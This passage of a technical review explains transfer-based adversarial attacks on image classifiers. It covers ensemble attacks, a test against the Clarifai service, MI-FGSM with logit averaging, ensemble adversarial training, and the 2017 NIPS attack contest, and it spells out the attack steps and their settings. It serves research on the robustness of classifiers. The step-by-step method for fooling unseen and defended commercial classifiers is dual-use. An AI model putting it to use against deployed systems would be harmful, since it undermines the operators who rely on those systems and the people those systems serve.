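In the non-targeted attacks, the target model correctly classified at most 6% of the images made with the ensemble, which were less distorted than those made with single surrogates. The paper's text gives the comparable figure for single surrogates as 12% or more, but its tables include lower values, such as 5% for VGG-16's images on GoogLeNet. The ensemble did no better against GoogLeNet, though it changed the images less. Random noise was far less effective than either method, with the networks still labelling 67% to 86% of the noisy images correctly at a distortion of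 23.6.

These non-targeted attacks minimized −ln(1 − p(y)), where p(y) is the probability of the true class, instead of maximizing the usual cross-entropy. The gradient of this loss with respect to the true class's logit is proportional to p(y), so it is large while a network is right and shrinks once the network is wrong. With cross-entropy, the gradient is small while the network is right and grows once it is wrong.

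### The written objective and the actual procedure

Liu and colleagues describe the attack as probability averaging with equal weights, but they implemented a different attack. They computed a separate Adam update for each of the four surrogates, with a learning rate of 8, and added the sum of the updates to the image.

Probability averaging weights each surrogate by its share of the total probability that the surrogates give the chosen label. Suppose four surrogates start by giving that label probabilities of 0.001, 0.00001, 0.00001 and 0.000001. The first surrogate then has 98% of the weight, so the attack begins almost as a single-surrogate attack. Even when the first surrogate's probability for the chosen label reaches 0.999, it still influences the attack about 100 times as much as a surrogate at 0.00001.

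Separate Adam updates remove most of this imbalance, because Adam divides each surrogate's gradient by its recent size. In the first step, each surrogate's update is 8 times the sign of its gradient, so all four have equal weight in the direction each pixel moves. The 11% to 46% result therefore shows what four surrogates can do when they have similar influence, and is weak evidence for averaging probabilities in particular.

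### The test on Clarifai.com

Clarifai.com offered image classification as a commercial online service. Liu and colleagues did not know its models or training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. Papernot and colleagues had earlier attacked services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind by training a surrogate model on the services' outputs. Liu's team made its adversarial images without querying Clarifai.com, then submitted them to the service.

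They submitted the 100 original photographs and judged the returned labels correct. They then submitted 400 adversarial images, half made with VGG-16 alone and half with the ensemble of every network except ResNet-152. Each half contained 100 targeted and 100 non-targeted images. Most of the non-targeted images from each source misled the service.

The classifier gave labels unrelated to the true one to 76% of the ensemble's targeted images and 57% of VGG-16's. It gave labels close to the target label to 18% of the ensemble's images and 2% of VGG-16's. For example, a pug meant to pass for a sea lion got "sea seal" and "ocean", and rosehips meant to pass for a stupa got "Buddha" and "temple".

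The first comparison, 76% against 57%, is hard to interpret because the ensemble's images were more distorted (30.7 on average, against 23.6) and the team did not send the service any images with random noise. On the team's own five networks, noise with a distortion of 28 to 32 caused errors on 21% to 55% of images, so some of the extra failures may have come from distortion alone.

The gap between 18% and 2% is better evidence, because random noise never produced a chosen label on any of the five networks and extra distortion had not helped single surrogates to transfer one. However, all these figures depend on a measure the paper calls subjective. For example, the service labelled an image of an Old English sheepdog "veil" when the target was "abaya", and readers could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as a success. The test also covers only one service in 2016, long before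 today's commercial models.

### Boundaries that align and gradients that do not

Liu and colleagues also tried to explain why adversarial images transfer. They measured the cosine between the gradients of each pair of networks, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The averages were between 0.01 and 0.04, which is hard to reconcile with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that models end up with similar weights.

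The networks' decision boundaries were much more alike. The team moved a photograph of an anemone fish around a plane, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random perpendicular direction as the other. For each network, they marked the region where the label stayed correct, and the five regions lined up closely. The regions were also narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random axis. Moving backward along the gradient at first makes VGG-16 more confident of the true label, but the regions were narrower in that direction too, because the gradient changes a lot over such distances.

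The networks often gave the same wrong label too. Along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets first misclassified the fish as an orange. When two networks both misclassified an image built against VGG-16, their labels matched 13% to 40% of the time. A few common wrong labels explain little of this overlap. VGG-16 labeled 15% of these images "jigsaw puzzle" and ResNet-50 labeled 12% that way, but if these errors were independent, both networks would have given that label to less than 2% of the images.

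Unlike the other networks' regions, VGG-16's had a small hole where VGG-16 was wrong and the others were right. An attack that stops in such a hole fools only its surrogate, which would explain why the images with tiny distortions did not transfer. But the plots cover one photograph in one plane, so they are only an illustration.

It may seem odd that boundaries can align when gradients are nearly perpendicular. But a gradient describes the slope at one point, and the boundary is some distance away. Suppose an image can move in three perpendicular directions, u, v and w, and that two networks have the margins

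10 − u + 0.1 · sin(70v) and 10 − u + 0.1 · sin(70w).

Each boundary is a slightly rippled surface near u = 10, and the two surfaces are never more than 0.2 apart. At the starting point, where u, v and w are all zero, the gradients of the margins are (−1, 7, 0) and (−1, 0, 7). Their cosine is 0.02, which is typical of the real networks. The ripples are steep enough to dominate the gradients but too low to move the boundaries much.

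An attacker who follows the first network's gradient in a straight line wastes most of the movement on v and has to travel about 71 units, instead of 10, to get through both walls. Averaging the logits of four such networks, each with a ripple in its own direction, reduces the distance to about 36 units. The cosine between the average gradient and that of a fifth, unseen network is 0.039, about double the value for a single surrogate.

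A distortion of about 1.3 was enough to fool each of the five networks when the image was built for that network alone. Unlike in the example, then, the directions specific to each real network must produce more than harmless variation. VGG-16's hole may be one example of this.

Surrogates can also have gradients that are perpendicular to each other and still all be useful against the same target. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) proves that up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least α with a given gradient, as long as the space has that many dimensions. For α = 0.02, this allows 2,500 directions.

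*TRS* (2021), a study of how to train ensembles that resist transfer, treats the relationship more generally and notes that two boundaries can be arbitrarily close while the models' gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. This requires models that are not smooth, meaning their gradients change quickly from one point to the next, as in the rippled example. If both models are smooth, perpendicular gradients do guarantee low transfer. The paper also proves a minimum rate of targeted transfer, roughly of the form C − k√(1 − S), where S is the smallest cosine between the two models' loss gradients. This guarantee is weaker for less smooth models because they have a lower C and a higher k.

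Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found direct evidence of a shared part and a private part in real ImageNet networks. They averaged a network's gradient over many noisy copies of the image to smooth out fine variations. Using more copies raised the averaged gradient's cosine similarity with another network's gradient. They then split the gradient of a ResNet-34 into its smoothed part and the remainder. A small change along either part fooled the ResNet-34. A small change along the smoothed part also fooled a DenseNet-121, but even a large change along the remainder did not.

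Smoothing therefore provides some of the benefit of an ensemble with only one surrogate. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, it raised the success rate of non-targeted attacks built on a DenseNet-121 and tested on a ResNet-152 from 50.1% to 80.6%, with a bound of 15. It also helped attacks that already used several surrogates. With ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 as surrogates and a bound of 20, the chosen label was among VGG-16's top five guesses for 8.1% of images without smoothing and 29.7% with it.

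### Why one step could not reach a chosen label

Single-step targeted attacks failed even with an ensemble of four surrogates. Liu and colleagues tried stepping along the gradient and along its signs, as FGSM does. At a distortion of about 30, no network gave the chosen label for more than 1% of the images. This was true even of the surrogates, so poor transfer alone does not explain the failure.

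A one-step attack can only reach images on one straight line from the original, and few labels occur on that line. If the target label isn't among them, no step size will produce it. In the plane through the anemone fish photograph, each network predicted between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 possible labels. This evidence is indirect because the plane followed a non-targeted gradient, but it fits the results and explains why adding surrogates didn't help. Averaging gradients produces a different line, which still passes through only a few labels.

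The paper overstates its other explanation for the weakness of one-step ensemble attacks, that the ensemble's gradient is almost perpendicular to each surrogate's. When four perpendicular gradients have equal lengths, their average has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them, an angle of 60 degrees. A step along the average then has half the effect on each surrogate that an equally long step along its own gradient would have. A surrogate's gradient would be nearly perpendicular to the average only if it were much shorter than the others.

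Adam can change direction over its hundred steps, moving towards the chosen label as the gradient changes. In a plane through one of the resulting images, all four surrogates had a region with the chosen label, and these regions lined up well. ResNet-101, which the attack had not used, had a smaller region with almost the same centre. The models therefore share regions with the chosen label, but an attack has to search for them.

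### Why networks share weaknesses

Later work on smaller problems confirmed that different models' boundaries lie close together. Tramèr and colleagues compared a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on handwritten digits and on malware detection. They moved each input towards an adversarial version, towards the nearest input of another class, and towards a random point. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the input in all three directions. An attack that slightly overshoots the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's too. The main exception was when the support vector machine was the surrogate, which may reflect how the team implemented it.

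Close boundaries cannot fully explain transfer, because two models are equally close to each other but their adversarial images do not transfer equally well in both directions. Wu and colleagues found that I-FGSM images built on a DenseNet-121 fooled a VGG-13 58.7% of the time, compared with 15.9% in the other direction. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) avoids this problem by considering each adversarial image separately instead of the models' overall similarity. Whether an image transfers then depends only on where it falls relative to the target's boundary. This is correct, but it does not explain why so many images fall on the wrong side.

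In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer the answer that models learn many of the same predictive but fragile patterns. To test this, they altered training images so that a standard classifier gave each one a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the images to match. The new training set looked entirely mislabelled to a person, but a new classifier trained on it still did well on unaltered test images. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that really do go with the new labels. They accept that other kinds of adversarial image may exist.

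If shared patterns cause transfer, adversarial images should not transfer between models that learn different patterns. Tramèr and colleagues had already built such a case by adding a mark to two central pixels in images of the digits 3 and 7. The pixels' values had the same sign for a 7 and opposite signs for a 3. A quadratic model can use this mark, unlike a linear one. Small changes still fooled each model, but neither model's adversarial images fooled the other. Without the mark, more than 60% of adversarial images had transferred.

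Transfer also depends on how the models are trained. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared supervised training with methods that learn from images without labels, and found that adversarial images hardly transferred between them. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studied small models that represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. Transfer was 98% when the structure of the data led the models to arrange their features alike, and 5% when it did not. All five networks in the 2016 study had learned the same labels from the same kind of photographs, which favors transfer.

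Gradient similarity is a useful but incomplete guide to how well attacks transfer. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that it tracked transfer closely between classifiers of the digits 8 and 9, but noted that the size of the target's gradient also matters. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found a clear correlation between similarity and transfer for every pair of models it tested. But when a surrogate was trained past the point of best transfer, the similarity often stayed about the same while transfer got worse. *FlyHack* (2026) reports 50% transfer between small networks whose gradients had an average cosine similarity of −0.08, though from very few pairs.

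Smoothness may be much of what is missing. Adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother but also makes its gradients less like those of ordinary models. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that the added smoothness matters more when training uses very small perturbations, and the loss of gradient similarity matters more when it uses larger ones, so attacks made on a slightly robust surrogate transfer best.

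*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that a single surrogate trained to resist only very small changes was much better at targeted transfer than an ordinary one. The 4% or 5% ceiling for single surrogates in the 2016 results therefore applied to ordinary networks under the attacks of the time. Using an ensemble was the first way to exceed it, and choosing a better surrogate is another.

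## The momentum study that introduced logit averaging

The ensemble attack by Liu and colleagues set no bound on the change and added up a separate Adam update for each surrogate. Dong and colleagues attacked several surrogates under a strict bound, using one loss computed from the averaged logits. They also added momentum, a technique from optimisation in which each step depends on earlier gradients as well as the current one. Many later attacks build on their method, MI-FGSM (the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method), which appeared in 2017 and at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2018.

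### The attack, line by line

The attacker chooses a bound ε, a number of steps T, a decay factor μ and the ensemble weights. The step size α is ε/T, the image x₀ is the original, and the running sum g₀ is zero. Each step then has five parts:

1. Run the current image xₜ through every surrogate and average the logits: z = w₁z₁ + … + w_K z_K.
2. Compute one cross-entropy loss J from the softmax of z.
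3. Compute the gradient of J with respect to the pixels and divide it by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries.
4. Add the result to the decayed running sum: gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁.
5. Move every pixel by α in the direction of the running sum's sign: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).

A poster by Dong and colleagues adds an explicit clip to the last line. With α = ε/T, the clip is needed only to keep values between 0 and 255.

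Dong and colleagues divide each gradient by its norm because they noticed that the gradient's size varies between steps. The cross-entropy loss makes this variation large. With two classes, the error that multiplies the averaged margin's gradient grows about 55-fold, from 0.018 to 0.982, as an attack pushes that margin from 4 to −4. Dividing by the norm cancels this error, so each step counts equally before decay. Otherwise, the last few gradients would far outweigh the earlier ones in the running sum.

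The division comes after the averaging, so it doesn't correct for differences in logit scale between the surrogates.

### Two steps by hand

Suppose an image has two pixels, with values 100 and 150, and surrogates A and B both classify it as a cat. The only other class is dog. A's margin is 2 and B's is 1, so with equal weights the averaged margin is 1.5 and the loss is 0.201. The table shows how much each margin changes when the first or second pixel gets one level brighter.

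| | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original image | −0.09, 0.01 | −0.03, 0.03 | −0.06, 0.02 |
| After one step | 0.05, 0.03 | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.01, 0.03 |

At the original image, the error is 0.182, so the gradient of the loss is 0.182 × (0.06, −0.02), or about (0.0109, −0.0036). Dividing the gradient by its L1 norm, about 0.0146, gives (0.75, −0.25). The running sum was zero, so it is now (0.75, −0.25) too. With a bound of 16 and ten steps, α is 1.6, and the image becomes (101.6, 148.4).

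At the new image, A's response to the first pixel has reversed, which also reverses the average for that pixel. The normalised gradient is now (−0.25, −0.75). I-FGSM uses only this gradient, so it darkens both pixels to 100 and 146.8, undoing its first step on the first pixel. MI-FGSM with a decay factor of 1 adds the new gradient to the old one and gets (0.5, −1). Because the first entry is still positive, MI-FGSM brightens the first pixel again, and the pixel values become 103.2 and 146.8.

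This helps if the reversal is peculiar to A. B's margin has fallen by 0.19 on the MI-FGSM image and by 0.10 on the I-FGSM image, so an unseen model that responds like B would be easier to fool with momentum. If the reversal is not peculiar to A and lasts, momentum only delays the response to it. If the gradient stays the same at every later step, the first entry of the running sum falls to 0.25, then 0, then −0.25, and the pixel starts to darken at the fifth step.

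The decay factor determines how long old gradients matter. At zero, MI-FGSM is the same as I-FGSM. In the example, the new gradient outweighs the momentum at any value below a third. At 1, the attack adds up all its normalised gradients. Above 1, the oldest gradients count most. At 2, the first of ten gradients has 512 times the weight of the last, slightly more than the other nine combined. The attack then comes close to following FGSM's single direction in small steps.

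Dong and colleagues tried decay factors from 0 to 2 on Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, and found that transfer peaked at around 1. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* got its best results at 1.0 or 1.2 with a different surrogate, VGG-16. Both extremes turn MI-FGSM into a method that transfers less well, so a peak between them makes sense.

### Why momentum might help transfer

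Dong and colleagues attribute the benefit to avoiding the holes that Liu and colleagues had found, small regions where only the surrogate is wrong. They argue that I-FGSM can settle into such a region, while accumulated gradients carry the image past it. As evidence, they report that successive changes to the image had higher cosine similarity with momentum. This is weak evidence for the explanation, since momentum by design adds some similarity between successive changes. With a decay factor of 1, each running sum is the previous one plus a single new gradient.

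They also suggest that steadier directions produce larger changes overall. When α is ε/T, a pixel reaches the edge of its range only if it moves the same way at every step. A pixel that moves up seven times and down three times ends 6.4 levels from its original value instead of 16. Momentum reduces such reversals, so its images may use more of the permitted change. This can't be the full explanation, because FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full 16 and still transfers less well. Images built on Inception v3 fooled its successor, Inception v4, 28.2% of the time with FGSM, 22.8% with I-FGSM and 48.8% with MI-FGSM.

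Momentum's gain depends on how well the attacker has tuned I-FGSM, the attack without momentum. In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, MI-FGSM beat I-FGSM by 55.6% to 36.1% with ten steps, but by only 56.7% to 51.6% when each attack used its best settings. The paper's tuned I-FGSM attack on Google's image-recognition service took only two steps. So part of momentum's apparent advantage is that it lets an attack take ten steps without losing much transferability. This is still valuable, because an attack with one or two steps often fails on the surrogate itself.

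Wang and colleagues still use MI-FGSM as the default base for most other kinds of attack in their 2026 benchmark, including ensemble attacks, but it is no longer strong by itself. With one ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled the other twelve models 33.1% of the time on average, compared with 28.7% for FGSM and 75.7% for the best newer gradient method.

### The held-out test

Dong and colleagues compared the averaging schemes on four normally trained ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. They held out one as the target and attacked the other three together, weighting them equally. They used 1,000 ImageNet validation images that every model in the study labelled correctly. The perturbation bound was 16, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM ran for ten steps, and MI-FGSM's decay factor was 1.

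The table shows how often the held-out model gave a wrong label. Each cell lists the results for logit averaging, probability averaging and loss averaging, in that order.

| Held-out model | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7 / 42.7 / 42.2% | 72.1 / 62.7 / 63.1% | 87.9 / 83.3 / 81.9% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9 / 36.5 / 36.2% | 61.0 / 52.4 / 50.2% | 81.2 / 77.4 / 72.5% |
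| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8 / 35.8 / 35.2% | 54.4 / 46.9 / 45.9% | 76.5 / 73.9 / 70.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9 / 34.6 / 34.1% | 43.5 / 41.0 / 40.1% | 69.6 / 67.0 / 65.2% |

The choice of attack matters more here than whether losses or logits are averaged. Switching from I-FGSM to MI-FGSM raises the mean success rate of logit averaging over the four targets from 57.8% to 78.8%. With MI-FGSM, switching from loss averaging to logit averaging raises the mean by 6.2 percentage points.

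ResNet-152 was the hardest target in every column. It was the only target whose surrogates all came from the Inception family, which fits the earlier finding that a model is harder to fool when its architecture differs from those of the surrogates.

I-FGSM beats FGSM in every row, whereas FGSM usually does better with one surrogate. This fits the overfitting explanation, since a change that exploits a quirk of one surrogate does little to the other two. With three surrogates, extra steps make the attack better at exploiting weaknesses the models share.

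### Separating the two gains

The 87.9% success rate against Inception v3 comes from both momentum and the use of several surrogates. The single-surrogate results allow an estimate of each effect. In this table, "best single" is the surrogate of the three that did best alone against that target, and the ensembles use logit averaging.

| Held-out model | Best single, I-FGSM | Best single, MI-FGSM | Three surrogates, I-FGSM | Three surrogates, MI-FGSM |
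|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 37.8% | 69.8% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 22.8% | 62.1% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 24.7% | 54.9% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 22.8% | 50.6% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

For Inception v3, momentum alone raises the success rate by 32.0 points, the ensemble alone raises it by 34.3, and the two together raise it by 50.1. The separate gains can't simply add up, because that would take the success rate past 100%. Momentum multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by 3.8, and the ensemble multiplies it by 4.3. Applying both factors would give a success rate of about 91%, close to the 87.9% observed, so the two improvements overlap only a little.

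For an attacker who already uses momentum, the ensemble adds 18.1 to 21.6 percentage points over the best single surrogate. This gain understates the ensemble's practical value, because an attacker can't know in advance which surrogate will be best. With MI-FGSM, success against Inception v3 ranged from 53.6% to 69.8% depending on the surrogate. However, three surrogates need three gradient computations per step, and the study did not give the single-surrogate attacks equal computation.

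Targeted attacks remained much harder. For these, Dong and colleagues tripled the bound to 48, took 20 steps and used six surrogates, including some adversarially trained models. Held-out, normally trained models gave the chosen label to 11.4% to 17.6% of the MI-FGSM images, compared with 3.3% to 9.0% of the I-FGSM images. FGSM never exceeded 0.5%, even on the ensemble it attacked. Momentum at least roughly doubled targeted transfer, but most images still failed.

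### Do logits always win?

The paper claims that logit averaging consistently outperforms the other two schemes on both the attacked ensemble and the held-out model. On held-out models, it wins all twelve comparisons, leading the runner-up by 1.3 to 9.0 points. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 70% has a margin of error of about three points, so the smallest leads would mean little on their own. The comparisons also share images and surrogates, so they are not independent. Still, chance alone would be unlikely to favour the same scheme every time.

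On the attacked ensemble, there are two exceptions, both with ResNet-152 held out. Probability averaging succeeded on 99.9% of images with I-FGSM and 99.8% with MI-FGSM, while logit averaging succeeded on 99.6% with both. The gaps are three and two images out of 1,000, too few to matter.

The same row has some of the smallest differences between schemes on the held-out model. Its three surrogates are all Inception networks, and the choice of scheme should matter less when the surrogates' outputs are similar. This evidence is only suggestive because there are just four targets.

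Loss averaging was the weakest scheme on the attacked ensemble in every row of the table. Under I-FGSM it succeeded 93.8% to 98.2% of the time, compared with 99.5% to 99.8% for logit averaging. This would be expected, since loss averaging does little to change the predictions of surrogates that are still confidently right.

### Later comparisons

*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* repeated the comparison with newer models. Its four surrogates were ResNet-18, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet, and its targets included two vision transformers, which have a very different design. With MI-FGSM and ten steps, logit averaging succeeded 82.3% of the time, probability averaging 73.5% and loss averaging 72.4%. The three methods ranked in the same order as in the 2017 study, with a larger gap.

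A fourth approach, attacking the surrogates one after another instead of averaging them, did better than all three, succeeding 85.2% of the time. The paper explains this as a greedy strategy that makes faster progress when the number of steps is limited. Normalisation may also contribute. If the attacker divides each surrogate's gradient by its norm before adding it to the running sum, no surrogate can dominate because of its logit scale or confidence.

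The exception is the 2022 experiment by Cai and colleagues, in which loss averaging matched or beat the other schemes. That experiment differed from the 2017 study in almost every respect.

| | Dong and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | any wrong label | a chosen label |
| Surrogates | 3 | 20 |
| Loss | cross-entropy | mainly a margin loss |
| Ten steps of | 1.6 levels | 4.8 levels |
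| Ensemble weights | equal and fixed | equal at first, then adjusted using the target's answers |
| Test images | 1,000 | 100 |
| Targets | 4, each held out in turn | VGG-19 |

The goal of the attack is probably the most important difference. With cross-entropy, loss averaging neglects the hardest surrogates in a non-targeted attack, which hurts it in the 2017 experiment. In a targeted attack it concentrates on those surrogates instead, which is an advantage.

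The margin loss is unlikely to be the main reason, because Cai and colleagues report similar fooling rates for it and for cross-entropy. This similarity makes sense for a targeted attack, since both losses focus the optimization on surrogates that the image has not yet fooled.

The effect of step size is harder to assess. At 4.8 levels per step, a pixel can reach the bound of 16 in four steps, and the attack clips any movement beyond it. Cai and colleagues chose this size because it worked best for them, and explain that it leaves more pixels at the bound. Momentum may also leave more pixels there by reducing reversals, so a large step could provide part of the same benefit. It is not obvious why this would favour one averaging scheme over another.

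The number of surrogates could matter because a collection of 20 networks from many families is more likely to include one with unusually large logits, which would dominate the logit average. Averaging margin losses has a similar problem until the image fools that surrogate. The larger collection also included VGG-13 and a version of VGG-16, two close relatives of the target, so the test shows little about targets with unfamiliar designs.

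*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) provides separate evidence that the scale of the logits affects targeted ensemble attacks. It tested ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception v3, holding out each in turn and attacking it with an equally weighted ensemble of the other three. Attacks using plain cross-entropy transferred poorly. Rescaling the logits with a temperature of 5, or according to their margin, improved transfer considerably. A higher temperature spreads the remaining error across more of the wrong classes, so the attack suppresses more of the classes that compete with the chosen label. The experiment varied the scale but not the averaging scheme, so it doesn't show which scheme is best.

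None of these comparisons switches between targeted and non-targeted attacks while keeping everything else fixed, so the explanation based on targeted attacks remains untested. For non-targeted attacks with cross-entropy and equal weights, both direct comparisons favour averaging logits over the other two methods. For targeted attacks, the 2022 result is a good reason to try loss averaging first, though it is based on 100 images and one target.

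Researchers often adopt logit averaging without retesting the alternatives. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) chooses it for its simplicity and effectiveness, citing earlier work. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) averages the logits of two surrogates with equal weights to compare several newer gradient methods.

### Making an image as training a model

Dong and colleagues end their paper by comparing making an adversarial image to training a model. Training adjusts a network's weights to perform well on a set of examples, with the aim that the network will generalise, meaning it will also perform well on new examples. An ensemble attack adjusts an image's pixels to fool a set of surrogates and, ideally, a new model too. The surrogates correspond to the training data, the held-out model corresponds to the test data, and transfer corresponds to generalisation.

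On this view, running I-FGSM on one surrogate is like training a model for a long time on a single example, which the model fits almost perfectly while generalising badly. Momentum and more training data both tend to help models generalise, so the paper argues that momentum and more surrogates should help adversarial images transfer. The reversal between FGSM and I-FGSM in the held-out test is consistent with this view, because longer training is less likely to overfit when there is more data.

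Taken literally, the analogy with training does not favour logit averaging. Ordinary training averages the losses on separate examples and never merges the model's outputs before computing a loss. Its closest equivalent is loss averaging, which did worst overall in both non-targeted comparisons. Dong and colleagues also suggested borrowing stochastic gradient descent, a common training method that updates the model after each example or small batch. The one-after-another attack in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* resembles this method and did best. The analogy seems more useful for suggesting methods to try than for predicting which will work best.

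The scale is also very different from that of ordinary training. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values to adjust, and the 2017 comparison had three surrogates to fit them to. Few people would expect a model with that many parameters to generalise from three examples. The bound must help the image generalise, because it limits how closely the image can fit each surrogate's quirks. The surrogates also carry far more information than ordinary training examples, since each was trained on over a million photographs.

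Standard generalisation guarantees assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source. But an attacker uses whatever surrogate models are available, often with related designs, and the target may come from a different source. Attacking ResNet-152 with three Inception networks is therefore like testing a model on an unfamiliar kind of data.

The comparison has nevertheless shaped much of the later research. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks on unseen models, describes it as the prevailing idea behind early transfer attacks. The comparison led researchers to borrow better optimisers and to alter the image before computing each gradient, much as people alter training photographs to get more varied data. The benchmark tested 98 combinations of two attacks. The best, with an average success rate of 78.5%, combined logit averaging with a method that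 divides the image into blocks and transforms each block differently.

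## Attacks on defended models: the 2017 NIPS contest and later FGSM variants

The comparison of averaging schemes used only ordinary classifiers as targets. Dong and colleagues also attacked three networks whose training included adversarial images, and then entered their method in a public contest against 107 defences. Defended targets were much harder to fool, by a margin that depends partly on whether the attacker's surrogates include models with similar defences.

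### Training on other models' adversarial images

Adversarial training mixes adversarial images, with their correct labels, into a network's training data. Kurakin and colleagues did this for an Inception v3 on ImageNet, making the images with one-step attacks on the network itself. The trained network resisted one-step attacks well. The researchers expected it to resist transferred attacks too, since images made with many-step attacks rarely transferred between networks.

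Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that this expectation was wrong. A network can reach a low loss in one-step adversarial training either by becoming hard to fool with any permitted image, or by bending its loss surface near each training image so that the gradient there is a poor guide to images that would fool it. The second outcome, called gradient masking, lowers the training loss because the attack images used in training are computed from that gradient and are therefore weak.

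The adversarially trained Inception v3 had at least partly taken the second route. One-step adversarial images built on the network itself gave an error rate of 26.6%, while those built on an ordinary Inception v4 gave 36.3%, so an attacker with full access to the target did worse than one without it. Adding a random step before the gradient step raised the 26.6% error rate to 64.8%. Adding a second gradient step instead raised it only to 58.3%, so the gradient at the original image was less useful than a random direction.

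In ensemble adversarial training, half the images in each batch are adversarial. They are generated using either the network being trained or one of a few fixed, pretrained networks. Training can't spoil the gradients of a fixed network, so the network being trained has to learn to resist the images generated from them.

The table compares this defence with the older one. The last column gives the highest error rate under any attack transferred from three networks that were not used in training. These error rates include images that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

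| Network | Fixed networks used in training | Error on ordinary images | Highest error under transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | none | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial training | none | 22.0% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 "ens3" | Inception v3, ResNet-50 | 23.6% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 "ens4" | Inception v3, ResNet-50, Inception-ResNet v2 | 24.2% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, undefended | none | 19.6% | 44.4% |
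| Inception-ResNet v2 "ens" | Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.2% | 27.0% |

The third fixed network made little difference to transferred attacks (33.4% against 34.0%). Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from separating the attacks from the network in training, not from the variety of the attacks. The defence does not protect against an attacker who can see the network and take several steps.

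They also give a theoretical guarantee against unseen attackers, but it holds only if the new attacker is not much stronger on average than the ones used in training. The training attacks each took a single step on a single network, so an attack with momentum and several surrogates may well fall outside the guarantee. Their own tests showed little sign of this risk. FGSM was the strongest transferred attack they tried, and attacking the three outside networks together worked no better than attacking them one at a time.

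### Six surrogates against a defended target

Dong and colleagues used the three networks labelled "ens" above, plus the four ordinary ones from their earlier comparison. They held out one defended network and averaged the logits of the other six with equal weights, running the attack for 20 steps with a bound of 16. The single-surrogate column shows the best of the four ordinary networks, with ten steps.

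| Held-out model | Best single, MI-FGSM | Six, FGSM | Six, I-FGSM | Six, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 ens3 | 26.1% | 15.4% | 18.6% | 37.6% |
| Inception v3 ens4 | 21.7% | 15.0% | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 ens | 15.7% | 6.4% | 9.9% | 23.3% |

Adding momentum to I-FGSM (MI-FGSM) at least doubles its success rate on every defended target. The rates are still far below the 69.6% to 87.9% that MI-FGSM reached on ordinary targets with only three surrogates. Averaging six models also isn't enough by itself, since I-FGSM on all six did worse in every row than MI-FGSM on the best single surrogate.

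The success rates rise considerably if the attacker can concentrate the change in some pixels. In a second test, Dong and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change at each pixel, and the momentum attack fooled the three defended models on 59.8%, 66.5% and 56.4% of images. They set the limit to the length of a change of 16 at every pixel. This allows every image that the per-pixel limit allowed and many others, so the second test is strictly easier for the attacker.

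More seriously, each ensemble contained the other two defended models. Ens3 and ens4 share an architecture and two of their fixed training networks. When ens4 is the held-out target, the ensemble still includes ens3, which closely resembles it, so the 40.3% may overstate what ordinary surrogates could achieve.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* reports a related test by Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who placed fourth in the contest's defence track. He attacked seven undefended surrogates with a different, optimisation-based method, also with a maximum change of 16. The images fooled ens3 38.1% of the time and the defended Inception-ResNet 23.8% of the time, almost the same as the 37.6% and 23.3% above. The match could be a coincidence, since the attacks differ and his percentages are all multiples of 1/160, which suggests that he used only about 160 images. But his test shows that rates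 of this size are possible without defended surrogates.

Defended surrogates also make the attack weaker against undefended models. Berdibekov's attack fooled an ordinary Inception v4 80.6% of the time with seven ordinary surrogates, 62.5% with five ordinary and four defended ones, and 21.9% with the four defended ones alone. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target has a defence therefore has to compromise between success on defended models and success on ordinary ones.

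### How the contest worked

Google Brain organised the contest for the 2017 NIPS conference on machine learning (now NeurIPS). It had separate tracks for non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Entrants submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret images with ImageNet labels. The attack programs could not query the defences.

The organisers split the images into batches of 100 and randomly chose a limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 on pixel changes for each batch. If an attack changed a pixel by more than the limit, they moved the pixel's value back within it. Each program had 500 seconds per batch, which limited how many surrogates and steps an attack could use.

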